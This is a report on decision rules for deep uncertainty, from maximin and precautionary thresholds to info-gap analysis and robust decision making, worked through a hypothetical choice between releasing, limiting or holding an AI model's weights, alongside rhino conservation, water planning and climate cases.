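In the release table, only Release can lead to a loss of 1000. Phillips-Robins thinks policy choices often carry catastrophic risks in both directions. AI is one of his examples, since it might design cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Suppose "costly to withhold" includes a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop, and Hold's payoff there falls from -120 to -1200. The worst payoffs are now -1000 for Release, -150 for Limited release and -1200 for Hold, so maximin selects Limited release. If Limited release is unavailable because the weights must either be published or stay in-house, maximin selects Release.

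This result is awkward for anyone who expects precaution to restrain developers. They could answer that the pandemic story is less credible than the story about failed safeguards, and they may be right, but under maximin it doesn't matter how credible an outcome is once it is on the list.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that AI is nonetheless a prime case for maximin. Computer scientists writing in the newsletter AI Snake Oil disagree. They argue that nobody can quantify the risk of extinction from AI and that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law, since governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. He concludes that when a new technology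 creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe, regulating it is better than waiting until its costs and benefits are easier to measure.

Tokson also argues that estimates of extinction risk have some basis. A forecaster can break the scenario into parts, such as the development of AI more capable than people, its misalignment with human goals, and the extinction of a displaced species. Each part has some precedent, and multiplying their probabilities gives a rough estimate. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more.

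Tokson's appeals to the 10 percent estimate and to maximin are hard to reconcile. If the estimate is good enough to act on, maximin is unnecessary, because ordinary expected value already favours Limited release at a 10 percent chance of "unsafe". The figure is only illustrative here, since the survey asked about AI in general and not about a single release. If the estimate is not good enough to act on, Tokson needs some other ground for calling the risk meaningful. Perhaps the best reading is that the estimate only has to show that the threat is realistic in Gardiner's sense.

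Tokson's practical proposals are also much milder than maximin. He welcomed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it two weeks after the article appeared. Tokson also concedes, as a strict follower of maximin could not, that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms.

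Other critics object to the form of precautionary regulation. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that risk frameworks built on precaution suit older data-driven systems better than large language models, and that rules for specific applications are preferable. Such rules are sensible for harms that a regulator can observe and correct, but they offer less protection against a catastrophe that a single user could cause with a general-purpose model before any of them took effect.

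### Farber's three questions

In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) considers how a government agency might apply such ideas. US agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. The 2003 guidance he examined called for several scenarios when agencies had no probabilities, but included little on how to construct or use them. Farber feared that agencies would treat possible catastrophes as a side issue because they were the hardest part to quantify.

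Farber favours weighing the best case against the worst, as the Hurwicz rule does. The official has to decide which outcomes are the best and worst that are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. He calls this rule α-precaution, because it guards against missing large benefits as well as against disaster. With equal weight on both cases, Limited release scores -40, Hold -60 and Release -450. The arithmetic is simple enough for legislators and journalists to check, and it leaves the value judgement with elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in a technical model.

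Much depends on what officials count as "plausible enough". If they decide that "unsafe" is too far-fetched to consider, the rule selects Release at any pessimism weight, and public argument about the weight has no effect on the decision.

Farber also describes three versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophes that Sunstein had set out earlier. The mildest requires regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version requires them to pay for a margin of safety, as people pay for insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its price. The most aggressive requires them to try to eliminate the worst case.

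We can apply the insurance version to the release by assuming probabilities for illustration, say 2 percent for "unsafe" and 10 percent for "costly to withhold". Moving from Release to Limited release then lowers the expected value by 13.4 points and cuts the possible loss in "unsafe" by 850. Moving from Limited release to Hold lowers the expected value by another 76.6 points and removes the remaining 150 points of possible loss. The first move therefore gives up about 1.6 points of expected value per 100 points of protection, and the second gives up about 51. Many people who would gladly accept the first trade would refuse the second.

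### Severity, probability and plausibility

Most precautionary rules that officials could administer contain a threshold, a fixed level beyond which the rule bars a release or requires safeguards. A threshold can apply to how bad the harm might be, how likely it is, or how strong the evidence for it is.

A severity threshold sets the largest loss that society will accept. Farber mentions safe minimum standards, under which regulators first discard options known to be dangerous. Some evidence suggests that people find such limits natural. According to Sunstein, when experimenters asked people how to distribute goods, most wanted the highest average subject to a floor that nobody could fall below. The choice of limit determines which options are allowed. With a limit of 200 points, the developer must discard Release but can choose freely between the other two options. With a limit of 130, only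 Hold is allowed. If the regulator sets the limit at 100, no option is lawful, because even Hold can lose 120.

A probability threshold caps the chance of a specified bad outcome. Engineers and regulators often use such caps, which Farber calls reliability constraints. But the same cap cannot be right for harms of different sizes. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01 percent risk of a nuclear power plant accident might be acceptable when a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this rule.

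A plausibility threshold concerns the evidence for a harm. The philosopher Hopster lists its names: Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner's restriction to "realistic outcomes", and a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A UNESCO definition quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* combines plausibility with severity by requiring action against "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain".

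Before physicists built some particle accelerators, a few scientists suggested that a collision might produce a strange form of matter that would collapse the Earth. Without a plausibility threshold, that suggestion alone could outweigh every benefit of the research if extinction is bad enough. Phillips-Robins objects that a plausibility threshold is really a probability threshold, because it can only be set correctly with numbers, and a regulator who has the numbers might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

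The objection is strong, but we can sometimes tell which side of a threshold a probability falls on without knowing its exact value. Evaluators might find that a model guides novices through the hard steps of making a known pathogen, and that ordinary users can bypass its safeguards. Nobody could calculate the chance of catastrophe from those findings, but they could still convince most people that the chance is not negligible, which is enough for some decisions.

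### Break-even probabilities as thresholds

A break-even probability shows where such a line should go. If the chance of "costly to withhold" is 10 percent, Release and Hold are both worth -12 when the chance of "unsafe" is 112/1100, or 10.2 percent. That is the break-even probability for this pair, and those for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

| Assumptions | Release or Limited release | Release or Hold | Limited release or Hold |
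|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of "costly to withhold" | 3.5% | 10.2% | 36.8% |
| 30% chance of "costly to withhold" | 3.8% | 12.4% | 46.8% |
| 10% chance, with losses in "unsafe" ten times as large | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

In each column, the option named first is better than the other only below the threshold. In the bottom row, the catastrophe is ten times as bad, so the developer must be far more confident of safety before choosing Release, which is consistent with Price's rule. In the middle row, withholding is more likely to do harm, so the thresholds are higher, though the one between Release and Limited release hardly changes.

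Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should adopt it without assigning probabilities within that range. The method fails when the possible results range from large net losses to large net gains. In the release decision, people can then use the break-even threshold to identify what they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

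### Avoiding an arbitrary line

If the threshold for Release is set at the break-even probability, a small misjudgement loses very little, because the two options are worth almost the same there. Like any threshold, it will still look arbitrary to a developer just on the wrong side of it. A threshold set elsewhere leads to larger losses. Suppose a regulator permits Release only when the chance of "unsafe" is below 1 percent, because 1 is a round number. Just above that threshold, a developer must choose Limited release even though Release is worth 22 points more. A threshold of 10 percent would permit Release when Limited release is worth up to 57 points more.

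The threshold also depends on which options the regulator compares. A regulator who compares Release only with Hold will use a threshold of 10.2 percent. If the chance of "unsafe" is 7 percent, that regulator will approve Release because it is worth 23 points and Hold is worth -12, even though Limited release is worth 53.6. The 10.2 percent threshold is right only if Limited release is impossible, and a developer who wants to publish its weights has an incentive to say that it is.

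The rule must also cover evidence that falls on both sides of the threshold, such as a credible range of 1 to 10 percent for "unsafe". A regulator can then choose a default by comparing the largest loss from each possible mistake. Within that range, wrongly choosing Limited release loses at most 22 points and wrongly choosing Release loses up to 57, which is a reason to require Limited release until better evidence arrives. If the range were 1 to 5 percent, the largest losses would be 22 and 13 points, which would favour Release even though it is the less cautious option.

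Finally, a regulator has to specify what counts as one release. A developer could divide a new model into four successive upgrades, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and so below the 3.5 percent threshold. If the chances are independent, the total is about 3.9 percent, which is above it. The regulator should set both the definition of a release and the threshold before the developer has test results, because by then the developer will know which definition lets the model through.

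## Info-gap analysis and its critics, 2001 to today

Break-even probabilities compare two options. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, built a decision method on a similar calculation for each option alone, which finds how wrong the estimates can be before that option stops being good enough. He set it out in a 2001 book as information-gap theory, usually shortened to info-gap. The gap is the disparity between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly, according to Integration and Implementation Insights (2019). Ben-Haim intended the method for cases where people have a best estimate but can't say how large its error might be. Unlike the lowest-expectation rule, an info-gap analysis doesn't need an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe.

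### Robustness, step by step

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, show how to apply the method when probabilities are uncertain. The analyst needs a formula for the result, such as an option's expected value, and then takes four steps:

1. Write down a best estimate, ũ, of the unknown quantities.
2. Draw a family of ranges around it. The range U(h, ũ) contains every value within a distance h of the estimate, so each range contains all the narrower ones.
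3. Set a requirement r, the lowest result the chooser will accept.
4. For each option, find the widest range within which even the worst result meets the requirement. The h of that range is the option's robustness.

If R(c, u) is the result of option c when the unknown quantities have the value u, then

robustness of c = max { h ≥ 0 : min over u in U(h, ũ) of R(c, u) ≥ r }.

The chooser takes the option with the greatest robustness. (Ben-Haim writes α for h, but this report uses α for the pessimism weight.) The ranges carry no probabilities. Ben-Haim (2010) denies that he treats all values as equally likely, arguing that a family of ranges is compatible with infinitely many probability distributions and implies no particular one.

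Suppose the developer's best estimate of p, the chance of "unsafe", is 0.02. Keeping the chance of "costly to withhold" at 0.10 again makes Release worth 100 − 1100p, Limited release 69 − 220p and Hold −12. If the required expected value is at least 0, meaning that the decision should do no net harm on average, Limited release meets the requirement until p reaches 0.314, so the estimate can be too low by about 0.29. Release meets it only until p reaches 0.091, which allows an error of about 0.07. Hold never meets it, because its value is −12 whatever p is.

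| Requirement | Release | Limited release | Hold | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.007 | fails | fails | Release |
| 61.25 | 0.015 | 0.015 | fails | tie |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.066 | fails | Limited release |
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.294 | fails | Limited release |
| -12 | 0.082 | 0.348 | any error | Hold |

### The requirement does the deciding

The most robust option depends on the requirement. It is Release when the requirement is above 61.25, Limited release when it is between −12 and 61.25, and Hold when it is −12 or lower, because Hold then meets the requirement whatever p is. This is uncomfortable for a method that people associate with caution. Under info-gap analysis, a developer that has promised its investors 70 should choose Release, even though an error of less than one percentage point in the estimate of p would break the promise.

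Ben-Haim accepts that the choice depends on the requirement and regards this as a strength. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) describes an "innovation dilemma", in which a new option, such as a new vaccination programme or genetically engineered seeds, looks better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain. Ben-Haim thinks people should keep the familiar option if it reliably provides what they need and change if it doesn't, so there can be no universal answer.

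That is reasonable when the need is real and already stated. Ben-Haim mentions a regulator that requires the probability of failure to be below one in a million per year, and an engineer can design to that. Nobody has such a figure for an AI release, and a developer, a regulator and a hospital would each propose a different one.

The method also ignores how far a result lies above or below the requirement. At a requirement of −12, Hold ranks above Limited release, although Limited release is worth 76.6 points more at the best estimate. At a requirement of 62, Release tolerates an error of 0.0145 and Limited release 0.0118, so Release ranks slightly higher. But if p turns out to be 0.20, Release is worth −120 and Limited release 25. The method treats these misses of 182 and 37 points as equal, which is a serious defect when one of them might be a catastrophe. Ben-Haim allows several requirements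 at once, so a regulator could add that no option may lose more than 200 in "unsafe". This would rule out Release, but only by adding an ordinary severity threshold.

### Opportuneness

Ben-Haim pairs robustness with a measure of how little luck a windfall needs. The chooser names a result w that would be wonderful, and the opportuneness of option c is the smallest error in the estimate that makes such a result possible:

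opportuneness of c = min { h ≥ 0 : max over u in U(h, ũ) of R(c, u) ≥ w }.

Here a smaller number is better. If the windfall is an expected value of 90, Release reaches it once p is 0.009 or less, which is only 0.011 below the estimate. Limited release is worth at most 69 and Hold at most −12, so neither can reach 90.

Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options of similar robustness. At a requirement of 61.25, this would select Release. He also points out that analysts of health and technological safety mostly care about robustness, and a regulator would need a special reason to break a tie by the best case when only one option can lose 1000.

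### One unknown number, and several

When p is the only unknown, its estimate has almost no effect on the ranking. An option's robustness is the critical probability at which it stops meeting the requirement, minus the estimate of 2 percent. Subtracting the same estimate from each critical probability does not change their order. At a requirement of 0, the critical probabilities are 9.1 percent for Release and 31.4 percent for Limited release, so a critic who estimates p at 5 percent will rank them the same way.

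This simple case also supports one of Ben-Haim's bolder claims, that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though the analyst knows no probabilities. Whenever p is low enough for Release to meet the requirement of 0, it is low enough for Limited release too. So Limited release is at least as likely to meet it, whatever anyone believes about p. Ben-Haim has proved similar results under particular conditions. He adds that robust strategies seem to be widespread among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition removes those who choose badly. That evidence comes from repeated decisions, so it has little bearing on a release that could go catastrophically wrong the first time.

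With two unknowns, the robustness ranking can depend on whether error is measured in percentage points or as a fraction of the estimate, and neither scale is more correct. Suppose the chance of "costly to withhold" is also uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.10, and Limited release is impossible because the developer must either publish the weights or keep them. Release meets a requirement of −30 for any p up to 11.8 percent, and Hold meets it for any chance of "costly to withhold" up to 25 percent. Hold is therefore more robust in percentage points, since its estimate can be off by 15 points and Release's by only 9.8. But Release is more robust when error is measured as a fraction of the estimate, because it still meets the requirement with an error of about 490 percent, compared with 150 percent for Hold.

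Which option is more robust now also depends on the estimates. If the best estimate for "costly to withhold" were 20 percent instead of 10, Hold could tolerate an error of only 5 points, and Release would be more robust on both scales. Greater robustness also no longer guarantees a greater likelihood of success, since each option may meet the requirement when the other fails.

### The Sumatran rhino

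Conservation biologists adopted the method early because they often have to act on guesses about small populations. Regan and colleagues used it to re-examine a 1980s decision about the Sumatran rhino, which by then survived only in a few small groups. An earlier analysis had favoured captive breeding because it had the highest expected value. Conservationists tried captive breeding, but it did not increase the population, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some of the groups.

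The simplified version has four possible causes of decline, each with a probability. It also specifies the probability that the population survives for 30 years under each combination of option and cause.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
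| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected chance of survival | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Captive breeding does best if the figures are right. Regan and colleagues then let every figure in the table be wrong by the same fraction, with the four probabilities still adding up to 1, and report that a new reserve overtakes captive breeding once the error reaches about 15 percent. They recommend the reserve to a manager who will accept a 0.07 chance of survival, and calculate that it still meets that requirement with errors of about 34 percent. If the manager requires 0.12, they recommend captive breeding, though it leaves little margin for error. No option meets a requirement of 0.2.

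Applying their formula to the table puts the crossover later, at an error of about 41 percent, where both options offer a worst case of about 0.07. The choices at the three requirements stay the same, but the reserve's advantage at 0.07 shrinks to almost nothing. The study shows that the option with the highest expected value can be the one that depends most on the estimates being right, as Release does in the release decision. It doesn't show that an info-gap analysis would have saved any rhinos, because Regan and colleagues chose many of the figures by judgement, for illustration, and they list several other possible reasons why captive breeding failed, including bad luck.

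### Is it maximin in disguise?

Ben-Haim called his theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". The Melbourne mathematician Moshe Sniedovich disputed this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), where he proved that the method is a special case of Wald's maximin.

In Sniedovich's proof, the chooser picks an option and claims how much error it can bear. Nature then picks the worst value of p within that error. If the option still meets the requirement, the chooser scores the size of the claimed error, and otherwise nothing. With a requirement of 0, claiming an error of 0.2 for Limited release scores 0.2, because the option is still worth about 21 when p is 0.22. Claiming 0.3 scores nothing, because the option is worth −1.4 when p is 0.32. Claiming 0.294 for Limited release gives the best worst-case score,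 and info-gap analysis gives the same answer. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich added that info-gap's measure of robustness was an old one, known as the radius of stability.

Gelman (2009) published a letter from a researcher who had written a couple of info-gap papers but now had similar doubts, suspecting that the method was a variant of existing ones. Wintle and colleagues were more favourable, writing in a 2011 passage reproduced in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) that info-gap generalises maximin by finding the worst outcome at increasing levels of uncertainty.

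Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a person who uses his method as following maximin, by supposing the person believes that the uncertain quantity lies in a suitable range. But he argues that the two procedures can still lead the same person to different choices. Suppose a regulator knows that p is at most 0.20. Maximin again selects Limited release, because its worst expected value is 25, compared with −120 for Release. But if the regulator requires an expected value of at least 65, Limited release fails even at the best estimate of p, where it is worth 64.6. Info-gap then selects Release, which meets the requirement as long as the estimate is off by no more than 0.012. Ben-Haim would defend this choice by arguing that when no option can guarantee what the chooser needs, the chooser should take the one that provides it in the widest range of cases.

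He is right that the choices differ, and Sniedovich's proof is also correct. The proof applies maximin to a table of tolerated errors, while the regulator in the example applies it to a table of payoffs. The proof refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but an old method can still be useful. Engineers now use the connection to their advantage. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) plan how to run local electricity grids when demand and renewable supply are uncertain. They show that their version of info-gap is equivalent to a family of worst-case optimisation problems and use this to solve it faster. The regulator example makes a weak case for the method anyway, since few people would risk −120 instead of accepting 25 because the better option falls 0.4 points short of a target.

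### Searching near a bad estimate

Sniedovich's other criticism matters more. Under severe uncertainty the best estimate is likely to be badly wrong, yet the analyst searches outwards from it and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. He proved that the robustness of the best option stays the same however much the full region of possible values grows. For example, limited release would tolerate an error of 0.29 whether the upper limit on p was 35 percent or 90 percent.

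Sniedovich illustrated the problem with an investor who splits a sum between two assets and requires a return of 10 per unit invested. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust split puts 60 percent into the first, with a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates are both 20, the most robust split is half and half, with a robustness of about 14.1. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the first asset's share rises from 0 to 100 percent. An investor who has no confidence in the estimates has no reason to prefer one of these answers to another. He concluded that info-gap cannot give reliable answers under severe uncertainty, because if the estimate is good enough to make the answer reliable, the uncertainty is not severe.

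Ben-Haim (2010) replied that the analysis is not local, because the family of ranges usually grows without limit. In 2012 he added that small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while large robustness justifies it over a wide area. He also called Sniedovich's phrase "voodoo decision making" tendentious. The reply about unlimited ranges seems to miss the point, since the analyst still stops at the first failure. The 2012 reply is better, because an option that survives very large errors has passed a demanding test, whatever estimate the analyst started from.

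The criticism is more damaging for some problems than for others. When p is the only unknown, no option improves as p rises, so an option that fails at one value of p also fails at every higher value, and the ranking doesn't depend on the estimate. But in the choice between Release and Hold with two unknowns, changing one estimate reversed the answer.

Sniedovich also campaigned outside journals. *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2013) describes his efforts since 2006 against the spread of info-gap in Australian research centres, and Sniedovich (2022) was still reviewing new publications critically. In the title of a letter listed in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, Burgman and Regan, who both worked on the rhino study, defended the theory as filling a gap in ecology.

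Hayes, Barry and colleagues reviewed the method's use in ecology in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), the most useful outside assessment. They shared the worries about sensitivity to the first estimate and the local search, and added that analysts choose the scale of error arbitrarily. They also found that ecologists applied the method almost entirely to uncertain parameters. The studies typically ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about whether errors in different parameters are correlated, although these uncertainties can be just as severe. They advised ecologists and managers not to use the method by default.

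Hayes and colleagues' remaining concern was the ad hoc use of plausibility, which they call incompatible with the theory's core premise in a passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013). The problem arises when someone has to act on a robustness figure. A regulator who finds an error of 0.29 reassuring must think it implausible that p is above 31 percent, which is the kind of upper limit the method was supposed to avoid. Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement. It is partly that, but whether p could be 10 percent, at which Release would fail a requirement of 0, is a question of fact.

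### What an analysis of an AI release would need

Nobody appears to have published an info-gap analysis of a decision to release an AI model. Ben-Haim's website lists applications in engineering, medicine, national security and climate change, among other fields, but not in AI. Some writers on AI and long-term risk do refer to his work. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites it when defining deep uncertainty, and the forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* describes info-gap as one of several tools for people concerned with long-term risks.

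*Robust decision analysis for environmental management of groundwater contamination sites* (2013) lists the four components an analyst would need for an info-gap analysis of an AI release: a model of the system, a nominal case, a description of how the estimates might be wrong, and a performance goal. Hydrologists have simulations of how pollutants spread, and often run them 100,000 to a million times for such an analysis. No comparable simulation connects the failure of a safeguard to an epidemic, so the analyst would have to use a simple formula and expert guesses.

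The nominal value of p would probably be a product of several estimates. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a capable attacker gets past the safeguards at 20 percent, and the chance that the attacker then causes a catastrophe at 10 percent, which gives a p of 2 percent. Release still meets a requirement of 0 if p is about 4.5 times as high. But if both estimates are too low by the same factor, a factor of about 2.1 is enough to use up that margin. For Limited release, the factor is about 4. A single blind spot in the testing could easily make both estimates too low, so the ranges must include cases where both are too low.

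Widening the ranges would not reveal a mistake in the formula. For example, if thieves could steal the weights of a model kept in-house, Hold would also get worse as p rises, and it would only appear to be immune to any error in p.

Someone has to set the requirement. Regan and colleagues ask whose interests a conservation analysis should serve, since the agency that pays for a rescue, the party in power and the wider public may want different things. The question is more pressing for AI release because the developer gains from a high requirement. Any requirement from 62 to 78 makes Release the most robust option, so a regulator who lets the developer see the robustness table before setting the requirement is letting it choose the option.

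## Robust decision making and comparisons of the rules, 2003 to today

Info-gap analysis searches outwards from one best estimate and stops at the first failure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, for which Milnor had written about games against nature, developed a method that searches the whole range of assumptions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call it robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. A computer works out how a plan would do under hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. People then study the cases where the plan does badly, change it and run the computer again. Lempert, Popper and Bankes took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by Kenneth Arrow on climate policy, and they also apply it to disputes about which model is right and how to value the outcomes.

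Robust decision making is a procedure for finding out what a choice depends on, but the people responsible still have to make the choice.

### Testing a plan until it fails

Analysts usually make a prediction first and then recommend the plan that suits it. Robust decision making starts with the plan. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

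1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the facts they are unsure of.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each option under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes, a step known as scenario discovery.
4. Everyone compares ways of protecting the plan against those conditions, then either settles on one or goes back to the first step with a new plan.

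Their main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan for the next 25 years ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases. Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than planners expected.

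If the agency kept the same plan but checked supply against demand every five years and corrected any large gap, the failures fell to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand water recycling and storage for dry years, which left 25 failures. A more ambitious package would have removed nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out, and the agency had no formula for weighing the added difficulty against the added safety.

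The 2003 study narrows the final judgement further. Lempert and colleagues used a simple model of a rich North and a poor South to look for policies that, if adopted now, would best balance economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They first tried fixed goals for reducing pollution. In a future where reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, these goals wrecked the South's economy. The team replaced them with a policy named Safety Valve, which relaxes the goals once the cost passes 1 percent of economic output. A computer search showed that this policy also failed, in 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst future found, pollution grew unchecked and set off waves of epidemics.

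They brought in odds only after this. They calculated that someone should switch from Safety Valve to the policy that did best in those 51 futures only if they considered each of the 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 failures would then have a combined probability of about 19 percent, compared with 2 percent if all futures were equally likely. Because this break-even probability applies to the whole group of futures, citizens or their representatives have one fairly clear question to answer, whether the group deserves that much weight. The researchers leave that to them as a judgement about "the futures they wish to bet against".

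Lempert and colleagues measured performance by regret but did not simply choose the policy whose maximum regret was smallest (minimax regret). Following Savage, they point out that a group using this rule gives an extreme view as much influence as one that most members hold, and that members can change the result by lying about their beliefs.

### A map of the release decision

The release example is small enough to analyse without a computer. Let p be the chance of "unsafe" and q the chance of "costly to withhold", both between 0 and 1. The expected value is 100 − 1100p for Release, 70 − 220p − 10q for Limited release and −120q for Hold. Comparing these in pairs shows that Release has the highest expected value when p is below (3 + q)/88, Hold has the highest when p is above (7 + 11q)/22, and Limited release has the highest in between.

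| Chance of "unsafe" | q = 0% | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 10% | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release |
| 35% | Hold | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release |
| 45% | Hold | Hold | Limited release | Limited release |
| 60% | Hold | Hold | Hold | (impossible) |

The map is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. The boundary between Release and Limited release lies at a value of p between 3.4 and 4.5 percent, whatever the value of q. A developer and a regulator choosing between those two options therefore gain almost nothing from studying how badly hospitals need the model. The same study could settle a choice between Limited release and Hold, because that boundary ranges from about 32 to about 55 percent. Some large disagreements don't affect the choice. If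 one person puts p at 5 percent and q at 0, and another puts p at 30 percent and q at 40 percent, both should choose Limited release.

A map can also show that a conclusion depends on an unexamined assumption. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and eventually renewed, a law under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. During the debate, RAND varied 17 assumptions. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured victims nothing. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption reversed the result.

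A regulator could make the same mistake with a model release. If p is 35 percent and the regulator never considers the harm from withholding, Hold looks best. Limited release is better than Hold once q exceeds 6.4 percent.

Scenario discovery needs a definition of failure. Suppose an option fails if its expected value is more than 20 points below that of the best option. With q at 10 percent, Release fails when p is above 5.8 percent and Hold fails when p is below 27.7 percent. Limited release fails when p is above 45.9 percent, and also when p is below 1.25 percent, because it then denies the model to too many people. With dozens of uncertain quantities, analysts use statistical software to find such conditions.

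The developer can use these conditions to revise the options. Limited release does worst when p is low because it leaves out useful users, so the developer might extend it to every hospital and power company that can verify its staff. Suppose this changes the payoffs to 75 in "safe", -170 in "unsafe" and 90 in "costly to withhold". The new version fails at the low end only when p is below 0.4 percent, but at the high end it starts to fail at 44.3 percent instead of 45.9 percent. The developer has to decide whether the improvement at the low end justifies the loss at the high end, but doesn't first need to agree with anyone on the value of p.

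The map does not show where on it the real world lies. It also assumes fixed payoffs, and the payoffs can matter more than q. If q is 10 percent and the loss from Release in "unsafe" ranges from 500 to 10,000, with the other payoffs unchanged, the boundary between Release and Limited release ranges from 8.2 percent down to 0.3 percent. People who argue about how likely a catastrophe is may really disagree about how bad it would be.

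### When different kinds of robustness agree

"Robust" has several meanings, and a plan may be robust in one sense but not another. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple simulation of a town that gains from polluting a lake. Above some level of pollution, which nobody knows in advance, algae choke the lake, perhaps permanently. The paper compares maximising expected value, following the precautionary principle and three approaches to robustness. One gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on assumptions, another looks for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

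The three robust approaches led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that such strategies may be better than maximising expected value when uncertainty is deep enough and there are plenty of options. They also think robust methods can express the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

The release example gives a similar result if q is 10 percent, the best estimate of p is 2 percent, and p could be as high as 20 percent. Limited release is somewhat worse than Release at the best estimate and far better at the top of the range. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness in much the same way, as accepting slightly lower expected performance in return for much better results in the worst cases. Limited release is also the only option whose expected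 value stays above 0 over the whole range. It keeps more options open than Release, because a developer can add users later.

This agreement depends on the requirement, since only Release can meet a requirement as high as 70. The lake study likewise shows that the approaches can agree on one problem, not that they generally will.

Jim Hall, Lempert and four colleagues compared robust decision making with info-gap analysis in a study published in 2012. They applied both methods to the same choice among four greenhouse gas emissions paths, where the climate could change suddenly after passing an unknown threshold. According to the draft abstract reproduced in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the recommendations were "similar but not identical". The methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of partial knowledge about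 probabilities. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both only summarise trade-offs for people to judge.

The hostile review that quotes the draft objects that info-gap writers, including Ben-Haim, had always said their method ranks options by robustness. The objection seems fair, since info-gap analysis does produce a ranking once the analyst has fixed a requirement. The review also notes that the uncertain quantities had only 2,662 possible combinations of values, so a computer could easily have checked each strategy against all of them instead of searching outwards from an estimate. There is little reason to prefer the partial search for a problem that small.

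### When the rules disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest comparison, covering eleven rules and three water problems. It studthe performance of 72 plans for supplying water to southern Adelaide in Australia under 125 scenarios, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy under 28 scenarios, and 11 flood-protection plans for an invented Dutch river, modelled on a stretch of the Rhine, under 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of rules, the study calculated how often both put a pair of plans in the same order. Some of the results appear below, where "best case" means judging a plan only by its best result.

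| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and equal probabilities | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |
| Minimax regret and Hurwicz | 93% | 98% | 89% | 100% |

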